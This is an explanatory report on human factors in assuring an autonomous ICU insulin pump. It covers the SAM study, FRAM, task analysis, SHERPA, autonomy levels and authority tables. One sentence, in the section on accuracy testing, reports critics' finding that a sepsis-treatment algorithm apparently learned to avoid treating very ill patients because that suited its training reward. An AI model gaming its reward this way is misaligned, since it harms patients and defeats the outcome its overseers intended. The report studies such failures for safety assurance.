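# Human factors in the safety assurance of AI and autonomous systems that work with clinicians

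## Why the clinical team, and not the AI alone, has to be made safe

Safety assurance is the work of gaining justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. When the system includes an AI that advises doctors and nurses, or acts on patients alongside them, this work requires human factors as much as software engineering. Human factors is the discipline of studying how people interact with the other parts of a system and designing the system to suit them. It matters, for example, when an infusion pump in intensive care continuously measures a patient's blood glucose and adjusts the flow of insulin by itself while a nurse looks after the patient.

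Suppose the patient is 68, has type 2 diabetes, and has developed sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) after pneumonia, and so needs tighter glucose control than usual. The pump has managed septic patients well before, but this time its software does not detect this need. It still aims for the ordinary range, and reaches it. No alarm sounds, because every reading is within the pump's limits. The nurse, who may have a dozen infusions running and a ventilator to watch, glances at the pump, sees a steady trace and turns back to a falling blood pressure. For hours, the glucose is too high for this patient. Together, the algorithm and the nurse harmed the patient, although the algorithm controlled glucose to its target and the nurse set priorities competently.

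Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe a version of the same case in which the patient is saved. The clinician spots the discrepancy because the pump displays reasons for its decisions that a clinician can interpret, and because the clinician has been trained in how the pump can go wrong. A test of how well the algorithm controls glucose would not examine the display or the training.

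The clinical system consists of the staff, the patient, the pump, the other equipment, the procedures and the ward. The pump's software is the AI component, the part that uses AI to advise, decide or act. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to patient harm, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. Here the hazard is a glucose level too high for this patient with nobody acting on it. An engineer who inspected only the pump would miss it, and so would a manager who reviewed only the nurse.

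A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, aviation, defence and medicine have since taken it up. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) treats justified confidence in the machine learning as a core part of the safety case for autonomous systems that learn from data. The rest of the pump's safety case has to give reasons to believe that a busy nurse will notice when the machine learning is wrong.

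### What the pump takes over

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the same patient's care at three levels of technology. In the manual version, the nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by eye, covering the patient's identity, the prescription and the syringe, then programmes the insulin pump, starts it, and adjusts the rate as test results come back. In the automated version, barcodes replace these checks. The pump programmes itself, starts without final human confirmation, and alerts the nurse only when something already on record, such as a steroid prescription, makes the standard protocol likely to fail. The autonomous version also chooses the protocol. It reads glucose from a sampling device in a central vein, works out this patient's insulin requirements, and changes the rate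 before the glucose drifts, all within preset limits.

The 2020 analysis by Sujan and colleagues places these capabilities on a scale from 0 to 5, which they adapted from the one car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. The smart pumps of the time, which check drug and patient identity, were at level 2, and the autonomous pump is at level 5.

There are good reasons to want autonomous infusion pumps, because current practice is not very safe. One estimate puts medication errors in England at up to 237 million a year, with more than 700 deaths, and errors in giving drugs are about five times as likely with intravenous doses as with others. Unlike pumps, nurses get tired and distracted.

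Glucose is hard to control in a septic patient. A member of the hospital's education staff, interviewed by Sujan and colleagues, listed some of the reasons: steroids disrupt glucose levels, adrenaline changes how the body handles glucose, staff start feeding the patient and stop again after vomiting, and some of the other drugs come dissolved in sugar solution. A nurse at the bedside knows most of this without trying, but the pump has only the data it receives from its sensors and the electronic record.

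### What a test of accuracy leaves out

Most published evaluations of clinical AI have tested an algorithm alone on a narrow task, often with impressive results. In one example from the 2020 analysis, a neural network detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with over 95% accuracy on two test sets. In another, the developers of an algorithm for treating sepsis found that mortality was lower, on average, where doctors' decisions had matched its recommendations. Critics replied that the algorithm had apparently learned not to treat very ill patients, a strategy that suited its training reward but that no intensive care unit could follow.

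Researchers have less often followed AI into working clinics. Where they have, Sujan and colleagues report, clinicians and AI together have generally improved less than the earlier studies on stored data suggested. That was their reading of a small literature in 2022, and algorithms have improved a great deal since. A better algorithm does not settle the matter, though, as a little arithmetic shows. For a pump error to go uncorrected, the pump has to err and the nurse has to miss it:

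P(uncaught error) = P(pump errs) × P(nurse misses it, given that the pump has erred)

A test of accuracy estimates the first factor only. Take some invented numbers. A pump that errs on one patient-day in 100, next to a nurse who catches nine errors in ten, lets one error through in 1,000 patient-days. Now replace it with a pump that errs on one day in 500, and suppose that the nurse, after months of seeing it work, catches only half of its errors. The answer is still one in 1,000, and a fivefold gain in accuracy has bought nothing. If the nurse still caught four in five, the new pump would let through one in 2,500, which is a real improvement. Nobody can tell from the accuracy figure which of these hospitals they are in. (The sum also ignores under-reliance, the opposite failure, in which staff reject or ignore output that is correct.)

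### The lesson from control rooms and cockpits

Other industries ran into this problem decades ago. Their engineers automated partly to get rid of unreliable human operators, but the operators stayed and their job changed. Bainbridge (1983) gives the classic account in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who typically has to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. Skills fade without use, and even a motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The operator therefore takes over out of practice and without an up-to-date understanding of the process, just when a fault calls for more skill than usual.

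Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. An insulin pump could hide a worsening infection this way. If the infection makes the patient's body respond less to insulin, the pump gives more and the glucose trace stays flat. A nurse adjusting the rate by hand would have had to raise it three times in a shift, and might have wondered why.

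An intensive care nurse told Sujan and colleagues that an autonomous pump "would probably only free up seconds", because nurses on the unit adjust pumps while they are looking at the patient, assessing them and making decisions. Automating the adjustment therefore removes one of the occasions on which nurses build situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

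The evidence from aviation is more serious, but mixed. Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed in 2009, killing 50 people, after its pilots responded to an aerodynamic stall by doing the opposite of what they had been trained to do. Loss of skill may have played a part. But Sujan and colleagues describe a simulator study of 16 airline pilots (Casner and colleagues, 2014) that found their hand-flying mostly intact. Their cognitive skills had declined more, including keeping track of position, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. A nurse who takes over from an insulin pump will rely mostly on cognitive skills.

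How far these findings apply to hospitals is less certain than the automation literature suggests. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found patient safety concerns in 31 of 140 studies. Only a few of the studies raised loss of skill or the difficulty of stepping back in after passive monitoring, and none systematically tracked either problem over time. The mechanisms are plausible on a ward, and researchers have observed them elsewhere, but the size of their effects on a ward is mostly unknown.

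### Three failures that recur

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, without enough checking. Role confusion is uncertainty or disagreement about which person or machine is responsible for a task at a given moment. A handover transfers control or responsibility between the AI component and a clinician, or between clinicians. It fails if it comes too late, reaches the wrong person or leaves out information the recipient needs.

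The nurse in the opening scene accepted a silence. Some researchers dislike that description because talk of over-reliance directs attention to the individual and away from whoever designed the display, the alarm limits and the staffing. The complaint is fair, and human factors specialists largely share it. *Understanding “Human Factors” is Not “Factors Associated with Being Human”* (2024), from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes human error as a reason to look for weaknesses in the system.

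The staff whom Sujan and colleagues interviewed worried about role confusion. One nurse imagined a coroner's inquest after a pump had stopped delivering noradrenaline, a drug that keeps up blood pressure, and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?" The nurse would still be responsible for the patient. In 1983, Bainbridge had passed on the general point that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same problems as any team that has not agreed who does what.

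It is hard to decide when the pump should hand over to a clinician. The member of the education staff gave an example in which the plan is one to two millilitres of insulin solution an hour and the regime allows four. The pump is already at four, and after 15 minutes the glucose reading is still very high, at 25. Should the pump go to six, eight or twelve, and at what point should it call someone? Calling early adds to the alarms in a unit where a clinician may hear more than 1,000 in a shift, but if the pump calls too late, the nurse has to take over in a crisis.

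Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for anticipating how people may fail at a task, why, and sometimes how often. *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), uses the term broadly, for both qualitative and quantitative ways of assessing the human contribution to risk. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) dates the first formal method to 1962, when Alan Swain presented his Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a symposium. Swain and his colleagues spent the 1960s collecting data on human performance, chiefly to make the assembly of American nuclear weapons more reliable. By 1975 he had applied the technique to nuclear power, and the full version, published in 1983, became central to the US regulator's work on reactor safety. A handbook by Kirwan covers later applications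 in chemical plants, offshore installations and shipping.

An analyst using human reliability analysis (HRA) breaks the task down, identifies what could contribute to an error, and then estimates the probability of error if the decision requires it. The second step is largely a search for performance-influencing factors, which are conditions such as time pressure or a poor display that make failure more or less likely. HRA usually attributes error to these conditions rather than to personal shortcomings, which is one reason it suits hospitals. One reason for caution is that its methods were developed around trained crews in engineered plants, and hospital wards are much less orderly.

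### The SAM project

The SAM study applied these methods to the insulin pump. Human Reliability Associates, a human factors consultancy, carried it out with NHS Digital, then the English health service's technology body, and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. A safety programme that the University of York runs with the Lloyd's Register Foundation funded the work. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the team wanted to know what assurance patients, professionals and regulators require, how well existing methods can evaluate highly automated infusion technology, and whether those methods could form the basis of an assurance strategy that would satisfy all of these groups.

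The clinical setting was one intensive care unit with 16 beds and about 1,300 patients a year. Between May and November 2019, the researchers interviewed 26 people for 20 to 45 minutes each: four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people from regulation and standards. They also applied three methods of analysis. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) is used to identify credible errors at each step of a task. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) models the functions of a system and how their everyday variation combines. The third method was NHS Digital's SMART approach, whose software the team used to map the infusion process with the autonomous pump in place. A consultant anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist took part in the analysis, which covered the current process first and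 then the future one.

SAM was a paper analysis of a future device, not a trial, so it could identify ways in which nurse and pump might fail together but could not measure how often they would. The interviewees were responding to a written scenario, and people are not always good at predicting what they will do with a machine they have never used. All of them had worked or been treated in the UK, and they were interviewed before the pandemic and well before the current generation of AI. The design is reasonable for finding risks to investigate, but a hospital deciding whether to buy such a pump would need much more evidence.

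That hospital, or the manufacturer, would start by describing how staff actually manage insulin and deciding who has authority for what, since nobody can predict errors in a task they have only read about in a procedure manual. Analysts can then check each step of the task for possible human errors, and after that look for hazards in the interactions, including those that arise when everyone does their own part properly, as in the opening scene. They need to compare their findings with the experimental evidence on over-reliance, handover, supervision and loss of skill before anyone estimates the probability of a human failure. The next steps are to test clinicians and AI working together, and then to prepare a safety case that meets the regulator's rules. Once the pump is in use, staff and the manufacturer have to keep monitoring it and learning from incidents, because the nurses will have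 changed how they work.

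## Describing the work and deciding who has authority for what

An analyst describing insulin care has to decide where the system ends. A boundary around the pump includes a sensor, an algorithm and a motor, and a boundary around the bed adds the nurse. Neither includes the doctor who prescribes a steroid on the morning round, or the trip to the CT scanner, for which staff disconnect all but the most critical infusions. Both affect the patient's glucose. The SAM project's recommendations, listed by the University of York, include analysing hazards at the level of the clinical pathway or the clinical system. For insulin, the pathway runs from the moment someone thinks the patient needs it until the infusion has ended and the record is complete. A workable rule is to include anything that can, within a shift, change the right dose or who is free to notice a wrong one.

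The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model helps the analyst describe what lies inside the boundary. It divides a work system into six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, physical environment and external environment. For the pump, the people include the patient, the relatives, the nurse, the doctor and the pharmacist. The tools include the pump and the prescription chart, and the external environment includes the regulator and the manufacturer. The analyst then looks for links between elements. For example, a rule that nurses should not leave their patients (organisation) makes it harder to find a second nurse to check a syringe (task), and a side room (physical environment) makes it harder still.

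Safety projects often skip this step. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects from the programme that funded SAM and found that only one, ASSIST, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. Seven of the projects were in health and social care, and the rest were in fields such as cars, shipping and mining. The ASSIST team used SEIPS, with observations and interviews, to work out what the Welsh Ambulance Service would need before it could use an AI platform already piloted in Copenhagen. Many more projects consulted stakeholders, and many teams seem to have assumed that a technology was human-centred if it directly affected people.

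The count of one is perhaps too strict, because SAM was among the 22 projects and its team had modelled infusion work in some detail. Even by a generous count, most of the projects had no description of the work in which their technology would be used.

### Recording what staff actually do

Work-as-done is how staff actually carry out the work, and work-as-imagined is how procedures describe it. The protocol on the SAM unit required a prescription before any drug. But Sujan and colleagues found in their 2020 analysis that nurses sometimes gave a drug first and asked the doctor for the prescription afterwards, depending on the drug's risk and urgency and whether the doctor was free. This broke the rule but helped the unit run smoothly, and an engineer who had read only the protocol would not have designed for it.

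To record work-as-done, an analyst observes staff and interviews them. Observation reveals habits that staff no longer notice, and interviews cover practices too rare to see in a few shifts, such as what a nurse does when every doctor is at an emergency on another ward. However, people tend to behave well when observed, and in interviews they tend to describe the official procedure rather than what they actually do.

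Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, relied mainly on asking clinicians about their work. The SAM team, which included clinicians from the unit, met roughly once a month from September 2018 to May 2019. The clinicians led two walks through the process and demonstrated the pumps and computer systems. They were also co-authors, which probably made them more candid about rule-breaking than outsiders would have been, but the description rests on a few people's account of their own unit. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* bases its model of surgical wound care on 28 observations. A manufacturer designing a pump for many hospitals would want both clinicians' accounts and observations, from more than one unit.

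### FRAM, step by step

Both teams used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is based on the premise that success and failure have the same source. People rarely have quite enough time, staff or information, so they make small adjustments all day, and these are usually why care works. Sometimes several adjustments combine to harm a patient, even though nobody has done anything unusual. In FRAM, this kind of combination is called functional resonance.

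The analyst first lists the functions, which are the things the system does, as short verb phrases: order insulin, check the syringe, start the infusion. The next step is to describe each function under six aspects. For "start the insulin infusion", the description might look like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | Starting the insulin infusion |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What sets the function going | An order for insulin |
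| Output | What the function produces | Insulin flowing at a known rate |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | A usable line into a vein; a completed double check |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | Ready-made syringe, pump, nurse |
| Control | What guides or limits it | Written prescription, protocol, the pump's dose limits |
| Time | What constrains its timing | A rising glucose; other drugs waiting for the same line |

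Functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an aspect of another. The output of "order insulin" is the input to "start the infusion", and a written order also supplies much of the control. The analyst then considers how each output can vary, chiefly in timing and precision, and follows the effect along the couplings. This produces a general model of what could happen, which the analyst can apply to a real case, a step known as instantiation. *Entangled in complexity*, for instance, took a model of hospital discharge, covering admission to 72 hours after the patient went home, and applied it to the experiences of two patients.

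Furniss and colleagues' infusion model has 38 functions. Only four concern ordering drugs, but variation in those four has large effects on later functions. An order may be written or verbal, may come before or after the drug is given, and may specify rate and dose or little more than "fluids". If details are missing, the nurse judges whether they matter enough to challenge the doctor. Challenging the doctor is easy when the doctor is at the next bed and less easy when the doctor has left the ward. The study describes this variation but does not measure how often prescriptions are incomplete.

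Suppose the patient's glucose jumps while the doctor is putting in a central line. The doctor tells the nurse to start insulin and will write the prescription afterwards. In FRAM terms, the input has arrived on time but most of the control is missing. To compensate, two nurses should hear a verbal order for a high-risk drug, and the nurse records the dose in the notes. The verbal order also creates a new function, because someone now has to make sure that a written order follows. The double check varies too, since nurses often do it together to save time, and sometimes after the infusion has started. Each of these adjustments is sensible on most days. But if the second nurse is out of earshot, the check comes late and the doctor is called away before writing anything, the patient could receive insulin at the wrong rate for some time.

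*A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care* applied FRAM to people with type 2 diabetes moving between care settings, and found the method valuable but lengthy and the result specific to its context. The SAM unit still prescribed on paper, so a hospital with electronic prescribing would have to draw its own model. Furniss and colleagues left out ordinary slips, such as doing the right thing to the wrong object, which hierarchical task analysis and SHERPA address.

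### If the pump refuses to start

The unit might then introduce an autonomous insulin pump that will not run without a complete electronic order. The designer could reasonably require this because insulin is dangerous, a written order leaves a clear audit trail, and a pump cannot judge, as a nurse can, whether a missing detail matters.

But the doctor is wearing sterile gloves and has both hands occupied. The nurse can wait while the glucose rises, interrupt the procedure, fetch an old pump that runs without the order but has none of the new safety features, or persuade a colleague to enter an order just good enough for the software to accept. The last option is probably the worst, because the record would look complete and the variation that remains in the work would be harder to see.

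Sujan and colleagues predicted in 2020 that rigid protocols would lead to new workarounds. The pump in their scenario requires an electronic order but allows a manual override, then sends the doctor reminders to complete the order. This is a better design because the reminders make a particular person responsible for the follow-up. The design also requires someone to decide which staff may use the override, at what doses, and how long the pump may keep running if the doctor ignores the reminders, since the task description cannot answer these questions.

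### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long described such permissions as levels. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises Sheridan's ten-level scale. At level 5 the machine acts once the user approves, and at level 6 the user has a set time in which to veto the action. The SAM scale mainly describes what a pump can do. In *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) instead ordered their five levels, 0 to 4, by how much people oversee the AI and who makes the final decision. At their level 2, the AI changes drug doses while doctors continually check, and a human makes the final decision. At level 3, the AI makes the final decision without continuous human oversight and signals for help when its uncertainty is very high.

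The newest of these schemes concentrates on permission. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a gradient from A0 to A4. The pump examples in this table are illustrations:

| Level | Name | What an insulin pump might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Display the glucose trend |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a new rate, which the nurse programmes |
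| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the new rate and wait for the nurse to confirm it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Change the rate by itself within fixed limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Revise its own plan for the patient as conditions change |

At A1, the machine only makes recommendations. A wrong one reaches the patient only if a nurse programmes it into the pump, and the nurse may notice the mistake while doing so. At A2, the machine prepares actions that are ready to carry out, so the nurse can put a wrong one into effect with a single press. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A nurse who presses "confirm" without understanding why the rate should change has not given informed authorisation, even if the log records that the change was authorised.

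At A3, people no longer give permission case by case, as they do at A2. They give it in advance and in general terms, when they set the limits and agree the conditions of use. Safety then depends on whether the limits suit the patient and whether someone can notice trouble and intervene. A pump that displays "rate will rise in 60 seconds unless cancelled" belongs at A3 under this definition, because silence is not explicit authorisation, though the pump might feel like A2 to a nurse.

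Liu and Liu classify a task and an action together, within the workflow where the hospital uses them, rather than giving a product a single grade. An infusion pump, for example, may change the rate by itself but have to call a doctor before exceeding a limit. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* similarly argues that a highly capable system has little delegated authority if a clinician must approve everything it does. The workflow matters because the same "confirm" button gives much weaker protection when one nurse is answering prompts from six beds.

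Authority can also differ between patients. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) describes most current uses of clinical AI as leaving all decision-making authority with clinicians, who see the AI's output either from the start or after their own first review. It proposes that an AI should act alone on some cases and only advise on others, according to defined criteria. For example, a hospital could let the pump manage uncomplicated patients at A3 and drop to A2 for anyone with sepsis. That would have helped the patient in the opening scene if someone had entered the diagnosis promptly.

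These scales classify the same pump differently. The autonomous pump is at the top of the SAM scale, level 5, because it learns the patient's needs. On the scale of Festor and colleagues it is probably at level 3, since the nurse does not watch it continuously and it has some means of calling for help. On the new gradient its rate changes are at A3, and its individual protocol could count as A4. Raters might disagree even about the rate changes, because a doctor did prescribe insulin for this patient, but hours earlier and without seeing each change. Liu and Liu acknowledge that independent researchers still have to test whether people agree on the classifications. Their examples illustrate the reasoning but do not establish that delegated action is safe. Liu and Liu also treat greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right choice.

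### How role confusion arises

Even when the level is written down, people at the bedside may have different ideas of who is doing what. Preston and colleagues warn that when responsibility for an AI is unclear, oversight of it can be poor and staff can miss hazards. This could happen on the insulin pathway.

Sometimes a person or a machine acts without having been granted the authority to do so. When an insulin infusion is about to run out and no doctor is available, a nurse may continue it in anticipation of a new order. This works because the nurse and doctor usually share an understanding of the patient's condition, and because the nurse knows that the order is missing and follows up to get it. A pump programmed to do the same would continue the insulin without that shared understanding. The doctor and nurse might each assume that the other had approved the extension.

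In other cases, two parties each expect the other to act. Furniss and colleagues note that after a verbal order, both the nurse and the doctor have to make sure a written one follows. Two people watching for the same omission should be safer than one, unless each relies on the other. The shift change adds to the risk because on this unit nurses hand over to nurses and doctors to doctors, and the two groups meet only on ward rounds. If the pump sends reminders, the nurse and doctor can rely on it too. In the opening scene, likewise, the nurse relied on the pump to sound an alarm, while the designers had relied on the nurse to notice what the pump could not detect.

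The clinician also now has two roles. A nurse is a user of the pump when loading a syringe and a supervisor when judging whether the pump is still working as it should. Sujan and colleagues give an example in which the pump estimates a 70% chance that the patient needs a different dosing scale and a 30% chance that the present one is right. It switches scales and shows an "uncertainty marker" to alert the clinician. A user might read the marker as information about a decision already made, while a supervisor might read it as a request for one. Unless training and the display make clear which is meant, two nurses on the same ward could respond differently to the same marker.

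### An authority table for the pump

A hospital can look for such confusions before it buys anything by writing down who may do what. It can start from IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical electrical equipment with some autonomy. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the report separates generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. The worked example below divides authority in a similar way. In it, to override is to replace the option the pump selected with another, and to stop is to halt the infusion.

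| Action | Propose | Confirm | Execute | Override | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start insulin | Doctor or nurse | Doctor | Nurse loads, pump starts | Nurse, on a verbal order | Nurse or doctor |
| Change the rate within limits | Pump | No case-by-case check | Pump | Nurse | Nurse, doctor or pump |
| Switch to another dosing scale | Pump | Unclear | Pump | Unclear | Nurse, doctor or pump |
| Exceed the limits | Pump or nurse | Doctor | Nurse | Doctor | Nurse or doctor |
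| Change the glucose target | Nobody | Doctor | Nurse enters it | Doctor | Nurse or doctor |

The third row shows the ambiguity of the uncertainty marker, and the last row covers the accident from the opening scene. A doctor can approve a tighter target for a septic patient, and a nurse can enter it, but nobody has the job of proposing it. The software didn't detect that the patient needed a tighter target, and no procedure required the nurse to question the range itself, so nobody had a reason to stop the pump, even though everyone could.

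The hospital could fill the empty cell by making the nurse responsible for reviewing the target every few hours, which adds work. Or the electronic record could prompt the doctor whenever someone enters a diagnosis of sepsis, which adds an alert and fails if the diagnosis comes late. In either case, the pump should display its target next to the current reading. The choice depends on how the unit works, so the description of the work has to come first.

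Naming a person in a cell is not enough if that person lacks the information or the means to act. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises guidance of October 2026 for AI that performs clinical functions. The association advises providers to define what the AI may do and what oversight it needs, and to assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The guidance is not binding, but it gives a good test for the table. A nurse who has authority to stop the pump but cannot see its target fails on knowledge. (Who takes the blame after harm is a separate matter.)

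It is less clear whether the entries should stay fixed. In a randomised trial of ways to divide responsibility between physicians and AI, Liu and Wu (2026) favoured a dynamic structure, which they concluded may let organisations use AI more fully without worsening clinicians' diagnoses. That trial concerned diagnosis, where a physician can stop and think about one case. A division of authority that changes with circumstances has a drawback on a ward at night, because staff have to know which version applies.

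### What staff and patients said

The 26 people whom Sujan and colleagues interviewed had views on several of these entries. The clinicians saw themselves as autonomous practitioners. An intensive care nurse often spends a whole shift with one patient, feels responsible for that patient and wants to control the treatment. Participants thought a manual override would help nurses feel in control and avoid confusion. They also wanted feedback showing what the pump was doing and whether it was checking the same things they would.

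Some of the technology developers feared that staff would distrust an unfamiliar machine, partly because of films about machines taking over, while a member of the hospital's education staff feared that colleagues would trust it too much. One former patient explained that people tend to accept whatever the National Health Service (NHS) endorses. Patients who trust a pump for that reason would accept an unsafe one just as readily, so their acceptance is poor evidence that a pump is safe.

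All four former patients valued the company of nurses. One was confident that the machines would do a good job and still said, "I don't think I could live with the machines continuously". Four survivors from one hospital cannot represent intensive care patients in general, many of whom are sedated, but their wish for company matters for safety as well as comfort. A nurse told the researchers that "sometimes looking at a patient you just know what they need", and that such knowledge cannot be put into numbers. If the pump frees nurses to work elsewhere, the person best placed to propose a new glucose target may no longer be at the bedside. The same nurse said that relatives might wonder why a nurse with no pumps to adjust was there.

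### Are levels too simple for shared work?

Some researchers object that a level of autonomy combines too much in one label. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four linked dimensions instead: the robot's own abilities, the kind of advice the AI gives, how much of the work continues without human intervention, and which people set the goals, approve risky steps, can overrule the system and answer for the result. Two pumps with the same label could differ on all four. The infusion study suggests a deeper objection. On a real unit, a nurse may suggest a drug, a doctor may partly agree, and they may work out the order together, which makes it hard to say who proposed it and who confirmed it.

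Defenders of levels can accept most of this. Festor and colleagues hold that a level is meaningful only for a given task and environment. Liu and Liu use the level to record who may execute an action and whether a person must authorise it each time. They describe separately how strongly the AI influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach and how far its scope can adapt. They also propose an "automation scope of practice", a record of what the AI may do and under what operating conditions, with controls to withhold, downgrade or suspend its actions when those conditions are not met. A level used in this way summarises one important fact about one action, and it becomes misleading when a manufacturer presents it as a property of the whole pump.

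A harder objection to answer is that an authority table is itself work-as-imagined, so staff will depart from it for the same good reasons that they depart from the prescribing protocol. This is a reason to test the table against the FRAM model before anyone approves it. The team can use both to work through a difficult night, with the doctor at an emergency on another ward, the second nurse on a break and the patient's glucose rising, and check whether the people named in the table would be there.

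## Predicting human errors step by step

Imagining one bad night will expose some gaps in an authority table, but nobody can imagine every scenario. Human reliability analysis is a more systematic way to find them. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) breaks the work into small steps, and a team then uses SHERPA to ask how a competent person might get each step wrong. A ward team can learn both methods, though doing them well takes more practice than the tidy results suggest.

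### Breaking the task into steps

In the 1960s, as automation turned much of the work in steel and petrochemical plants into watching and deciding, psychologists developed HTA to describe that work. Annett, one of those psychologists, advises analysts in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003) to start with goals instead of actions, because people can reach the same goal in different ways. A goal should be a state that someone can verify. "Glucose is within the pump's programmed range" can be verified, but the septic patient in the opening scene would have met that goal all night. The right goal is "Glucose is within the range that suits this patient", although it is harder to verify. Annett recommends agreeing on goals early with everyone who has a stake in the task.

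The analyst then divides the goal into sub-goals and the sub-goals into steps, which must not overlap and must together achieve the goal. The illustrative breakdown below for the pump assumes that the hospital has resolved the ambiguity over dosing scales by having the pump propose a change and wait for a nurse to confirm it.

- 0: Keep glucose within the range that suits this patient
  - 1: Set up the infusion (1.1 confirm the patient; 1.2 label and load the syringe; 1.3 start the pump)
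  - 2: Keep the pump informed of changes in feed, fluids and other drugs
  - 3: Supervise the pump (3.1 answer alerts; 3.2 review a proposed change of scale)
  - 4: Take back control (4.1 switch to manual; 4.2 set the rate)
  - 5: End the infusion and complete the record

A plan gives the order of the steps. Plan 0 might read, "Do 1, then do 2 and 3 together for as long as the infusion runs. If the pump cannot control the glucose, or the nurse doubts what it is doing, do 4. Finish with 5."

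The plan gives an early indication of where people will fail. They forget steps in a long fixed sequence, may apply the wrong rule at a decision point, and get distracted when they have to do two jobs at once. Annett also thinks that analysts underestimate problems with feedback, especially where an action takes time to show its effect. For example, a nurse who changes the rate of an insulin infusion has to wait to find out whether the change was right.

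An analyst could keep dividing steps indefinitely, so HTA needs a stopping rule. Annett's rule is to stop when p × c is acceptably low, where p is the probability of failing at a step and c is the severity of the consequences. Tearing open the syringe packet may go wrong fairly often, but this causes a delay of only a few seconds, so the step needs no further breakdown. Labelling the syringe rarely goes wrong, but a mistake could kill someone, so the analyst divides that step again. Data for p or c are rarely available, so the team usually has to estimate both.

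Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Detailed analysis of 'work as imagined'*, built an HTA of more than 115 steps for variable-rate insulin infusions on a vascular surgery unit in an English teaching hospital. They drew on 11 hospital documents and three focus groups with 11 staff in total. The HTA starts well before bedside care, with the writing of the hospital's guidelines. It describes "work as imagined", meaning how staff expect the work to go. The same staff said they used the guidelines selectively, often deferring to senior colleagues.

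Drawing 115 boxes in a meeting would be tedious, so Henderson and Hunter (2018), in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)*, prepare a draft from the documents and let workshop participants correct it. They are consultants at Human Reliability Associates, the firm that carried out SAM, and most of their experience comes from chemical sites. They warn against skipping the HTA just because a decent written procedure exists. People who review a procedure alone tend to change a word or two and approve it, whereas a group that has to say what each part is for will often rethink the method, and occasionally a site has dropped the task altogether.

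### From steps to errors

David Embrey devised SHERPA in 1986 for power stations, refineries and similar plants. The team assigns each bottom-level step of the HTA to one of five classes. Each class has its own list of error modes, and the five lists contain 24 modes in total. The examples below come from *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, which concerns an intensive care procedure for making an airway through the neck.

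| Class | Example | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Draw fluid from the feeding tube | Too long or too short; mistimed; wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right action on wrong object; wrong action on right object; omitted; incomplete; wrong action on wrong object |
| Checking | Look for an allergy wristband | Omitted; incomplete; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; mistimed; wrong check on wrong object |
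| Retrieval | Find out whether the patient needs spinal precautions | Information not obtained; wrong information obtained; retrieval incomplete |
| Communication | Hand over to the bedside nurse | Information not communicated; wrong information communicated; communication incomplete |
| Selection | Choose the alarm limits | Selection omitted; wrong selection made |

For example, "label the syringe" is an action, so the team goes through the ten action modes and drops those that make no sense for labelling. "Right action on wrong object" is credible, and the SAM team gave the example of putting a label on the wrong syringe.

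For each credible error, the team records the consequence and then the recovery, which is any later step where somebody could still catch the error. An error with no such step deserves more attention than its likelihood alone would suggest. The team then rates likelihood and severity and proposes a remedy.

The ratings of likelihood and severity are rough. In *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, low likelihood means there are no known cases of the error, medium means it happens occasionally, and high means it happens frequently. Its severity ratings range from no risk of injury, through minor injury, to serious injury or death. *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression* instead defines likelihood numerically, with "low" below one in 1,000 and "very high" above one in 50. Because scales differ between studies, a table of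 ratings should state which one it uses.

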